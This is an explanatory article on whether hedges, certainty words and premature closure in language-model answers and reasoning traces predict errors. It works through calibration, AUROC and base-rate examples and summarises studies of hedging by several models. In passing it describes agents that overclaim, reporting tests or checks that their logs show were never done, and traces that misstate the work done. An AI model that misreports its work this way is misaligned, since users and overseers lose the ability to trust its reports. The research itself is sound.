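# Signs of overconfidence and premature closure in language-model outputs as predictors of error

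## What it means for wording to predict error

A language model's output is overconfident when it sounds more certain than its grounds justify. People now take medical, legal and technical questions to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A reader who cannot check an answer has little besides its tone to judge it by. So it matters whether the wording, such as a "definitely" or a missing "probably", helps predict that the answer is wrong.

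### Where the tone comes from

Given the text so far, an LLM computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of existing writing. Fine-tuning, typically with human feedback, then makes it helpful and willing to follow instructions. Neither stage gives a model without tools a way to check a sentence against the world, so it writes invented citations as fluently as real ones. Web search and other tools partly solve this, but a model can still misread a page it has retrieved.

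A language model predicts hedges such as "probably" the same way it predicts any other word. Reference works rarely hedge a date of birth, so a model trained on them will tend to state dates flatly, including dates it has no basis for. Whether those dates are correct depends on how well the model learned them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that pre-training teaches regular patterns such as spelling far better than arbitrary facts. In the paper's simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper also reports what three assistants answered when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered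 "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. ChatGPT began by saying that the letters have several meanings, but it didn't hedge about whether its own answer was correct.

A model's internal probabilities carry some information about its accuracy, but much of that information is missing from the text it writes. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 variants of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched the models' accuracy best, and the percentages the models wrote matched it worst. When a smaller group of the models had to answer without options, hedged wording matched accuracy slightly better than token probabilities did, though both matched it poorly.

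### The vocabulary of sureness

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "might" or "I think". A *certainty word*, such as "definitely" or "clearly", strengthens it; linguists call these boosters or strengtheners. A *plain assertion* is a claim with neither. An *epistemic marker* is any expression that shows how sure the writer is, including hedges and certainty words.

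Researchers often find these markers by matching text against a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "perhaps", "likely" and "unclear" among its hedges and "obviously" and "undoubtedly" among its certainty words. It discards a match that comes just after a negation, so "not clearly" does not count as certainty. Such a list does not specify how much confidence each word conveys. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the range of confidence that an expression conveyed. The average range was more than 20 percentage points wide in every language, and Japanese speakers read high-certainty expressions as weaker than the others did.

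Models that reason at length write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before the final answer. Markers appear in the trace too, and they may not match those in the answer.

### Four signs

*Unwarranted certainty* means stating a claim more confidently than the evidence available to the model supports, whether or not the claim turns out to be true. Suppose a shopkeeper pastes in two months of sales figures and asks why March was worse. The reply "The fall was clearly due to your price rise" shows unwarranted certainty, because two months of figures cannot establish the cause.

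The term *premature closure* comes from medicine and means committing to a conclusion before gathering enough information. For example, a driver writes "My car won't start" and the model answers "Replace the battery" without asking whether the engine turns over. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, count it as premature closure when a model answers although asking, abstaining or referring the person onward would be safer. Softer wording does not fix the problem. If the model answers "It's probably the battery, so buy a new one", it sounds less sure but still hasn't asked whether the engine turns over.

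*Settled framing* is wording that presents an open or weakly supported question as decided. Suppose two small trials of a supplement disagree, and the model writes, "Since the supplement improves memory, the remaining question is dosage." That sentence contains no certainty word, but it treats the disputed benefit as background.

Finally, a model may state a guess as fact. Asked when a village library opened, it may write "The library opened in 1923" when it has no information about the date. A related fault in agents, meaning LLMs that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, is the *overclaim*, a report of work or checking that the agent's own log shows it did not do. "All tests pass" is an overclaim if the log contains no test run.

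These categories overlap, and the library date is also a case of unwarranted certainty. A more serious problem is that word-matching would miss several of the examples. Recognizing what is wrong with "The library opened in 1923" requires knowing what information the model had. Anyone can check a pasted document or a tool's output, but nobody can check what lies behind a fact the model produces from training, so researchers use substitutes. One is to ask the question repeatedly and see whether the answers conflict. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) builds its standard on that idea. It holds that wording should match the model's internal confidence, which shows in how consistently the model would repeat the answer. This standard is useful, but it doesn't test whether the model has evidence for the answer. A model that gives the same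 wrong date every time meets the standard while sounding sure, and Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes".

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

One claim is that outputs that sound certain are more often wrong. Another is that outputs that sound more certain than their evidence justifies are more often wrong. People infer the first claim from the second, but the first can be false even if the second is true.

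Take 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong. Twenty of them contain a hedge, and 12 of those 20 are wrong. That leaves 28 errors among the 80 unhedged answers. Now suppose someone inspects the evidence behind each unhedged answer and finds it adequate for 55 and inadequate for 25. Suppose too that none of the hedged answers claims more than its evidence supports. (All the figures are invented.)

| Answers | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
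|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Unhedged, adequate evidence | 55 | 10 | 18% |
| Unhedged, inadequate evidence | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Of the 20 hedged answers, 12 are wrong (60%), compared with 28 of the 80 unhedged ones (35%). The first claim, that sure-sounding answers are wrong more often, therefore fails. The second claim, that answers are wrong more often when they sound more certain than their evidence justifies, holds by a wide margin, since 18 of those 25 answers are wrong (72%), compared with 22 of the other 75 (29%).

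Seven of the 25 unsupported answers are right, but they are lucky guesses, and their certainty is as unwarranted as that of the 18 wrong ones. Even if the village library did open in 1923, the model had no grounds for the date. In a real test, *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models in May 2026, once in full and once with the key reference removed. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the models answered such questions anyway, they were right 48% of the time. Not every correct answer was luck, since some of the reduced questions still narrowed the answer down a good deal, but the Geronimo question no longer had enough information to identify the tribe.

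A sceptic could object that the second claim is nearly empty because weak evidence, not the wording, produces the errors. The table gives this objection some support, since unsupported plain assertions do only somewhat worse than hedged answers. If the two groups rested on equally weak evidence, they might do equally badly, and the wording would then add nothing to the forecast. The wording would still affect how much harm an error can do, because a hedge, unlike a plain assertion, prompts the reader to check. Yona and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors and treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis.

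### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write it as

Pr(c = 1 | p) = p,

where p is the confidence attached to an answer and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Among answers marked 70%, seven in ten should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bands.

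*Discrimination* is how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones. A model can have perfect calibration without any discrimination. If it attaches "90%" to every answer and is right 90% of the time, its calibration error is zero, but the label is no help in finding the wrong answers because the right ones carry it too. Ending every reply with "I may be mistaken" has the same problem. A model that attached 99% to each right answer and 98% to each wrong one would separate them perfectly, but its calibration would be very poor if it were right only 60% of the time.

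In tests by Terranova and colleagues, instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) generally made internal signals such as token probabilities better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, but worse calibrated.

The timing of a confidence estimate also affects what it can distinguish. Finlay and colleagues separate estimates made before reasoning, which can only concern the model's chance of solving the question, from those made afterwards, which can take the finished answer into account. If a model solves a problem on half its attempts, a perfect estimate made before reasoning is 50% every time. Such estimates can help identify hard questions, but not which attempts at the same question are good or bad.

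Discrimination is the more natural test for wording, since "I think" has no agreed numerical value. The standard measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for a similar reason. The percentages that models report are often on the wrong scale, but AUROC depends only on their order.

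### What a hedge is worth as a warning

If we treat each hedge in the 100 answers as a warning of error, we flag 12 of the 40 wrong answers (30%) and 8 of the 60 right ones (13%).

To get the AUROC, pair every wrong answer with every right one, which makes 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs. In 12 × 52 = 624 of them the wrong answer is hedged and the right one is not, so the warning ranks the pair correctly. In 28 × 8 = 224 pairs it ranks them the wrong way round. The other 1,552 pairs are ties, with both answers hedged or both unhedged, and a tie counts as half, as in the formula in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019):

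AUROC = (624 + ½ × 1,552) / 2,400 = 1,400 / 2,400 ≈ 0.58.

That is not much better than a coin toss, even though the gap between 60% and 35% looks large, because 28 of the 40 errors have no hedge. Treating *unhedged* answers as the risky ones, which is the popular view, would score 0.42, worse than chance. Checking the evidence flags 18 of the 40 errors and 7 of the 60 right answers, for a better AUROC of about 0.67.

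The invented hedges are close to real ones. Sadi and colleagues found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, with an AUROC of 0.56. They put "likely" in a middle category with plain assertions, but it would count as a hedge on the *Fragility* list, so figures from different studies are not exactly comparable.

One use of a warning is to let a model decline to answer. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the questions a model answered, and *coverage* is the share it answered. The two should be read together because a model can lower its selective risk by answering very few questions. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, models answered 98.3% of complete questions, with a selective risk of 39.1%. When the reference was missing, they answered only 66.3%, yet selective risk rose to 52.0%.

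Even with a better signal than hedges, withholding low-confidence answers to reduce errors can also remove many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and a confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers removed 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

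### The same warning at different base rates

The *base rate of error* is the share of all outputs in a setting that are wrong. In the example it is 40%. Suppose the hedge keeps flagging 30% of wrong answers and 13.3% of right ones, and only the base rate changes. Out of 1,000 answers:

| Base rate of error | Hedged and wrong | Hedged and right | Error rate if hedged | Error rate if unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
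| 2% | 6 | 131 | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 30 | 120 | 20% | 8% |
| 40% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 35% |
| 75% | 225 | 33 | 87% | 71% |

The AUROC is 0.58 in every row, but a hedged answer is probably wrong when the base rate of error is 40% and probably right when it is 10%.

Doctors handle the same problem with likelihood ratios, and *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) explains their clinical use. The ratio for a hedge is the share of errors it flags divided by the share of right answers it flags, so 30% divided by 13.3% gives 2.25. A hedge therefore multiplies the odds of error by 2.25, whatever the odds were before. If 10% of answers are wrong, the odds of error are 1 to 9, and a hedge raises them to 2.25 to 9, a probability of 20%.

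A detector's impressive score may depend heavily on the test set. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 whose warnings are correct 85% of the time. But its test data contain three wrong answers for every right one, so flagging answers at random would be correct 75% of the time. At one setting, the detector catches 56.9% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 29.7% of right ones. If only a tenth of answers were wrong, about 18% of its warnings would be correct at those same rates. Error rates on easy material are about that low or lower. Given several tries, 18 models could solve nearly all the elementary tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), though not reliably, and most warnings there would flag right answers.

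This assumes that the two flagging rates stay the same when the setting changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the equivalent rates for medical tests as stable in practice, though it acknowledges that they can shift in a different population. The assumption looks weaker for LLMs. When Sadi and colleagues tested the same models with the reference removed from the questions, the share of right answers containing a hedge doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. Anyone who wants to apply a hedge's track record to a different kind of question therefore has to measure it again.

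## Hedges and certainty words in final answers

### Forecasters and financial analysts

People hedge too, and researchers can check their forecasts against what happened. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied Good Judgment Open, a website where members of the public estimate the percentage chance of events such as a North Korean missile test and can add a written justification. The researchers excluded justifications that were very short or mostly copied, and people who had written fewer than five, which left 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people.

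They graded each person by the Brier score, which is the average of

(f − o)²,

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 5% for something that never happens scores 0.0025, and a forecast of 95% scores 0.9025, so lower is better. Users choose their own questions, so the researchers adjusted each score for how well everyone did on that question.

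They then compared the writing of the 500 best forecasters with that of the 500 worst. They looked at length, readability, strength of emotion, parts of speech, use of quotations, and attention to the past or the future. They measured uncertainty in two ways, with a neural network that labels whole sentences as certain or uncertain and with a standard list of tentative words. The best forecasters hedged more on both measures. They also wrote longer justifications (69 tokens on average, against 47) and quoted outside sources more often.

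Classifiers trained on the text could tell good forecasters from bad ones about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, an early language model, was 77.3% accurate on the 200 best and 200 worst forecasters, and 65.1% accurate with 1,000 in each group, because larger groups include more people of middling skill. In a simpler model that counted three-word phrases, "it seems unlikely" and "it is likely" predicted a good forecaster, and "it will be" predicted a bad one.

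These results compare people with each other, but a reader judging a single answer needs a comparison between forecasts by the same person. That comparison gave the opposite result. Zong and colleagues collected 16,044 notes in which 19 financial analysts predicted companies' earnings per share, and judged each error against that analyst's average. The more accurate notes contained fewer uncertain statements. The measured language features alone were weak predictors, correctly classifying notes as accurate or inaccurate 55% to 59% of the time. BERT, which used the full text, was correct 64% to 71% of the time.

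The two results are compatible. Skilled forecasters may hedge more overall, while each is still right more often when they sound sure. Among the 19 analysts Zong and colleagues studied, those who hedged more tended to have smaller average errors (a correlation of −0.24), but the sample is too small to settle the question. Similarly, an LLM that hedges often may be more accurate than one that never does, even if its hedged answers are its least accurate.

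Kotamraju and Blanco (2021), in *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, read by hand 400 justifications that people on the same website gave for their predictions. Half of the justifications were for wrong predictions, and all came from days when the researchers' own forecasting software got the question wrong. Of the wrong predictions, 62.5% came without a logical argument, compared with 47.5% of the right ones. Wrong predictions were also more likely to have justifications of fewer than 20 tokens (78%, against 65% of the right ones). One such justification, about whether Google's AlphaGo would beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, was "Software isn't good enough yet", which contains neither a hedge nor a certainty word.

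### Five models that nobody asked to hedge

Many studies of LLM wording instruct the model to express its confidence. Sadi and colleagues instead coded the hedges that models produced unprompted, which are what an ordinary user sees. Before scoring any answers, they publicly registered their predictions, including that models would still sound confident when wrong. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super on 142 questions: 59 from the trivia collection TriviaQA, 49 from the exam collection MMLU and 34 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

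Across complete questions and questions with the key reference removed, the models gave 1,169 answers. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |
| All | 518 | 651 | 44.3% |

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging was associated with error. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, which supports the registered prediction.

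These hedge rates also explain the low AUROC of 0.56. For a sign that is either present or absent, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two hedge rates:

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.568.

As in the invented example, most pairs of one wrong and one right answer are ties. In about 70% of them, both answers have a hedge or neither does. Even if the models had never hedged a right answer, the AUROC would have risen only to 0.62, because most of the wrong answers had no hedge. The same formula gives an AUROC of 0.575 for the missing arguments that Kotamraju and Blanco counted.

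The published AUROC of 0.56 is slightly below 0.568 because Sadi and colleagues scored wording on three levels and ranked answers with certainty words, such as "definitely", as the least likely to be wrong. Only 11 of the wrong answers (2.1%) contained a certainty word. The paper gives no error rate for answers with certainty words, but if more than ten right answers had contained one, the AUROC would have rounded to 0.57. At most ten were therefore right, so the error rate was at least 52%. That is higher than the 40% for unhedged answers in general, but it is based on at most 21 answers.

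The models hedged at very different rates, with Nemotron 3 Super hedging 17.5% of its errors and Gemma 4 31B hedging 39.2%. More hedging didn't reliably indicate a better model, although it had indicated a better forecaster. On complete questions, the two models that hedged the largest share of their errors also had the lowest error rates. But when the reference was removed, Nemotron had the lowest error rate and hedged the smallest share of its errors.

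The prompt may have kept hedges rare. The researchers told every model to answer "accurately and concisely", and a model can shorten an answer by leaving out "I think". They also used the lowest reasoning setting for three models and switched reasoning off for the other two. Hedge rates could be higher in ordinary chat.

### How the raters sorted the words

Two authors did the scoring, coding "I think" and "might" as hedged and "definitely" as assertive. "Likely" and "generally" fell into the middle level with plain assertions, so some of the 390 unhedged errors may have contained "likely".

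*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examined claims that a Qwen model and a Llama model made from their own knowledge rather than from a document. Qwen's claims with "I believe" or "likely" were right 41.7% of the time, compared with 58.7% for claims with no marker. For Llama, the figures were 51.2% and 61.1%. If "likely" worked the same way in the answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, counting it as a hedge would have raised the AUROC somewhat. Their paper doesn't break down the middle level, but the released answers would allow a recount.

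Agreement between the raters on verbal uncertainty was also poor at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.498. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The raters reread the definitions and rescored that column once, as their protocol allowed, and kappa rose to 1.0 on 359 responses. Two people can therefore apply the rule the same way once they have settled what it means, but a third person might not arrive at the same codes. The first attempt suggests that hedges are harder to recognize than a word list implies.

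Raters can also agree closely while making the same mistake. When judging correctness, the raters had a kappa of 0.853, yet both had marked requests for clarification, such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to", as wrong answers, although these replies don't attempt an answer. Sadi and colleagues reviewed 468 replies, with help from an AI assistant, and reclassified 247 of them as abstentions. The correction matters particularly for hedging, because if a rater codes "I'm not sure" as a hedge and the reply as an error, hedges appear to predict error better than they do. The figures above reflect the correction.

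A smaller flaw is that 14 of the questions, all from MMLU, refer to answer options the models never saw, as in "Which of the following…". Models answering the complete versions of these questions were wrong 91.8% of the time. Without the 14 questions, the error rate falls from 39.1% to 34.1% on complete questions and from 52.0% to 48.8% on questions with the reference removed.

### When the question leaves out its subject

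Removing the reference from an ordinary question leaves one that a careful person would ask about before answering. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time (31.7% to 35.9% across models), and otherwise answered. In 469 cases, a model answered both versions of a question. It was right only on the complete version in 97 of these cases, and only on the reduced version in 20.

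A model that answers "Of which tribe was this chief?" has to guess which chief is meant. It could state that guess by writing "Assuming you mean Geronimo". Models named their assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of 471 answers.

Hedging didn't predict errors any better on reduced questions than on complete ones. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to reduced questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also hedged a larger share of their right answers to reduced questions, so the AUROC for hedging fell from about 0.57 on complete questions to about 0.55 on reduced ones.

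In the same counts, the extra errors were among the unhedged answers, which were wrong 35% of the time when the question was complete and 49% of the time when it was incomplete. Hedged answers were wrong about 64% of the time in both cases. Unhedged answers were therefore much less reliable when the question was incomplete, though they looked no different.

### The accuracy behind each marker

Sadi and colleagues put all hedges into one group, but individual markers might predict error better. For example, if a model were right 90% of the time when it wrote "fairly certain" and 60% of the time when it wrote "probably", anyone who knew those figures could judge from the wording how likely an answer was to be right, even if the model used the words differently from people.

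Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, call this figure *marker confidence*. For a marker W, a dataset D and a model M,

Conf(W, D, M) = (1 / |Q_W|) × Σ 1[M answers q correctly],

where Q_W is the set of questions whose answers contain W, the sum runs over every question q in that set, and the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In other words, it is the accuracy of the answers that contain the marker. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as "Can a banana get a virus?", Liu and colleagues found 31 answers in which GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain". Twenty were right, so the marker confidence is 20/31, or 64.5%.

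The researchers tested seven models, all from 2024, on seven datasets covering general knowledge, arithmetic, medicine and law. The prompt told each model to include exactly one marker, such as "fairly certain", in its answer. The researchers measured how often answers with each marker were correct on one batch of questions, then used that figure as the confidence for new answers with the same marker. If 64.5% of the "fairly certain" answers in the first batch were correct, every new "fairly certain" answer got a confidence of 64.5%.

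When the new questions came from the same dataset, the markers had an average calibration error of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 16.6 points when the models were asked to state a percentage. The markers' error rose to 17.7 points when the new questions came from a different dataset. The better method varied by model. GPT-4o's stated percentages were better calibrated than its markers even within a dataset, while Llama 3.1 8B's markers were better calibrated than its percentages even across datasets.

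Much of the problem again comes from the base rate. On datasets where a model did well overall, its answers with any given marker also tended to do well, with an average correlation of 0.76. This would be fairly easy to correct for if the markers kept their order, because a user could check a few dozen answers in the new subject, adjust the overall accuracy they expect, and still treat "probably" as riskier than "fairly certain".

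The order of the markers also varied between datasets. Liu and colleagues ranked each model's markers by accuracy on every dataset and compared the rankings in pairs. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average correlation was 0.21, and the highest for any model was 0.37, for Qwen2.5 32B. Even between two sets of mathematics problems that differed in difficulty, the correlation was only 0.38 for one model and 0.26 for another.

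Small samples explain some of this. The main analysis includes markers that appeared only ten times, and the paper puts the uncertainty on such a marker's accuracy at about 23 percentage points, enough to change the ranking substantially. But the average stayed at 0.21 when the researchers kept only markers with at least 100 appearances. The stricter cutoff also leaves fewer markers to rank, which weakens this check.

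Liu and colleagues also criticize the models for having almost no markers with very low accuracy. Only 4 of 49 combinations of model and dataset included a marker whose answers were right less than 10% of the time. This criticism seems misplaced because every question was yes/no or multiple choice. If a model wrote "I have no idea" only when it was guessing, about half of its yes/no answers with that phrase would still be right.

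### The consistency behind each marker

A marker could be a poor guide to accuracy and still reflect the model's internal confidence in an answer. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this by measuring consistency instead of accuracy. They asked the model each question 20 more times and had another model judge whether each new response agreed with the original sentence. A contradiction scores 1, a response that doesn't address the point 0.5, and agreement 0. The sentence's internal confidence is 1 minus the average score. For example, if 15 responses agree, 4 contradict the sentence and 1 doesn't address the point, internal confidence is 1 − 4.5/20, or 0.775.

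*Marker internal confidence* is the average of these values over all the sentences that contain the marker:

MIC(E, M, D) = (1 / S) × Σ conf(s),

where E is the marker, S is the number of sentences s that contain it, and conf(s) is the internal confidence of each. As with any measure of consistency, a false answer that the model repeats every time still gets a confidence of 1.

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. These are some of the values for Qwen3-32B on obscure facts about people and works (PopQA), school science (SciQ) and spotting false statements in given answers (HaluEval):

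| Hedge | PopQA | SciQ | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| apparently | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

The words rank roughly as an English speaker would expect, but the answer consistency associated with each word varies a great deal between datasets. "Possibly" in a science answer went with more consistent answers than "probably" in an answer about an obscure film. Within PopQA, the range from "possibly" to "probably" is 0.16, about as large as the typical spread of values for a single word. The gap is much wider on HaluEval.

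For most models, the difference between hedging and not hedging largely carried over from one dataset to another, but the order among the hedges was much less stable. When Liu and Cohan compared marker order between datasets, the median model scored 0.77, which looks far steadier than the rankings in the 2025 study. However, they had counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. Without that marker, the score fell for 11 of the 13 models and the median dropped to 0.39. Qwen3-32B went from 0.88 to 0.27, and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, rising from 0.68 to 0.80.

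Hedged sentences did not always have lower internal confidence than unhedged ones. On SciQ, GPT-5's sentences with "most likely" had an average internal confidence of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for its unhedged sentences.

The markers also had similar values. Liu and Cohan divided the standard deviation of a model's marker values by their mean, and got between 0.08 and 0.29 depending on the model. At 0.08, markers that average 0.80 would typically lie about 0.06 from that average. Larger models within a family usually had steadier markers, but not better separated ones. Some of that steadiness may result from the lack of separation, since applying nearly identical marker values to a new dataset can't produce a large error. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error when the researchers did this, and it was also tied for the least separated markers.

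The prompt may have contributed to the bunching, since it told the models to convey their uncertainty by "precisely hedging". A model told to hedge will sometimes attach "likely" to an answer it would give every time, such as that the gas in fizzy drinks is carbon dioxide. Liu and Cohan also tried a stronger prompt, which told four models that they had excellent self-awareness of their own confidence, but the markers moved even closer together in all four.

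Markers are hard to identify correctly here too. In one example, GPT-5 wrote that colder oceans "are often more hostile" to algae, and the software recorded "often" as a marker, even though the word limits how widely the claim applies and doesn't show how sure the writer is of it.

### Reading a hedge, a certainty word and a plain assertion

*Don't Pick a Winner* separates certainty words from plain assertions and has enough examples of each to compare them. The table shows the error rates of its Qwen and Llama models alongside those of the five models that Sadi and colleagues tested. Because the questions differed, the rates are most usefully compared within each column.

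| Wording | Five models | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge such as "might" or "not sure" | 64% | 72% | 70% |
| Milder hedge such as "likely" | counted with no marker | 58% | 49% |
| No marker | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Certainty word | 52% or more | 20% | 29% |
| All answers | 44% | 38% | 40% |

A hedge is a reason to check the answer. In all three columns, clearly hedged answers were wrong well over half the time, compared with about four in ten answers overall. On easier questions, most hedged answers would be right, but they would still be worth checking first. Distinguishing "possibly" from "probably" helps less, unless someone has measured how that model uses those words on that kind of question.

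Certainty words are harder to interpret. Qwen and Llama were right more often when they used "certainly" than when they didn't, while the five models were wrong at least half the time on the few occasions they used such a word. The difference may come from how often a model uses them. Llama attached one to 42% of its claims, and the five models to fewer than 2% of their answers. Although Llama was more accurate when it used certainty words, about 31% of its errors still contained one because it used them so often.

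Plain assertions were wrong about as often as answers in general, differing by at most about four percentage points in any column. They also made up nearly three quarters of the errors by the five models and by Qwen. So if a model gets four in ten questions of some kind wrong, a plainly worded answer to one of them still has about a four in ten chance of being wrong.

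## Doubt and certainty in reasoning traces

Three quarters of the wrong answers Sadi and colleagues collected contained no hedge. Even when a model's answer has no hedge, the model may have written "I'm stuck, so I'll guess" a few lines earlier in its reasoning trace. Anyone who has the trace can search it for such remarks, whereas probing a model's internal activations requires access to its weights. Some developers release full traces, but OpenAI withheld those of its o1 and o3 models.

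### What a trace can reveal, and what it can misreport

A trace contains working that the answer leaves out. In an example from *TrAC* (2026), a trace ends by dividing both sides of an equation by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, and the model then gives 8 as its answer. The model may assign that answer a high probability because 8 has just appeared in the working. But a reader of the trace can see that x is 10, and the model produces 10 when given the same trace followed by "The final answer is". The TrAC method treats the disagreement between the two answers as a warning.

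Traces also help identify wrong answers when a model answers the same question several times. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2025) tested this on older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that comparing the reasoning behind five answers identified wrong ones somewhat better than counting how many of the five agreed.

However, a trace isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning explicitly rewards a correct answer, not valid reasoning. The model can therefore write doubts that have no effect on the answer, or omit things that did affect it. A coding agent's trace can also contain false claims about the work the agent did.

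*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared words such as "wait" and "but" at the start of sentences in the traces of three open models, before and after each model had settled on its answer. Both words were among the most frequent markers in both parts of the trace, so a "wait" doesn't show that the model is still undecided. The word could still predict error, since it can regularly accompany wrong answers without helping to produce them.

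### Counting words in 2025 traces

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) looked for such words in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 4,428 mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 72.5% of the mathematics problems and 8.6% of the exam questions, while Claude correctly answered 69.1% and 9.2%. The figures below describe these models from early 2025, which newer models have long overtaken.

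The researchers reduced words to their dictionary forms and kept those that appeared in at least 300 traces for each model on each test. For each word, they divided the accuracy of the traces containing it by the model's overall accuracy on that test. A ratio of 1 means traces with the word were as accurate as the average, and a lower ratio means they were less accurate.

| Word | DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | Claude, Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1, harder test | Claude, harder test |
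|---|---|---|---|---|
| complexity | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| guess | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| stuck | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| hard | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| probably | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| likely | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.92 |

When DeepSeek-R1 wrote "guess" while working on a mathematics problem, it was right about 30% of the time (0.42 × 72.5%). The estimates for the harder test are much less certain because the models got few questions right. The margin of error for "stuck" in Claude's traces is ±0.32, so the word may have made no difference there.

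Some of the 25 words most consistently linked to errors don't express doubt. They include "four", "called" and "positions", which probably reflect the type of problem. Both models did worst on discrete mathematics within Omni-MATH, so vocabulary from that subject could look like a sign of error.

No certainty word reliably marked correct answers. Only "so" was associated with above-average accuracy for both models on both tests, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues attributed that to chance. "Therefore" and "equation" were also associated with higher accuracy on average, but mainly because the models were better at the mathematics questions in the harder test. A shortage of certainty words is unlikely to explain the lack of a reliable marker, since *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found them in roughly 35% to 50% of the reasoning chains it sampled from models that handle images and text.

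The researchers also calculated a *hedging rate*, the share of sentences in a trace that contain at least one expression from a fixed list. The list includes "would", "should", "rather" and "basically" as well as "might" and "perhaps", so "the total would be 12" counts as a hedged sentence. The median rate was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on the harder test.

Higher hedging rates were weakly correlated with lower accuracy. On Omni-MATH, the correlations were −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On the harder test, they were −0.10 and −0.04, and Claude's could easily be due to chance. In a straight-line fit, hedging rates account for 5.8%, 2.0%, 1.0% and 0.2% of the variation in correctness, respectively (the squares of the correlations).

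These correlations can be converted into rough AUROCs for comparison with hedges in final answers. If hedging rates followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, then

AUROC = Φ(r / √(2a(1 − a)(1 − r²))),

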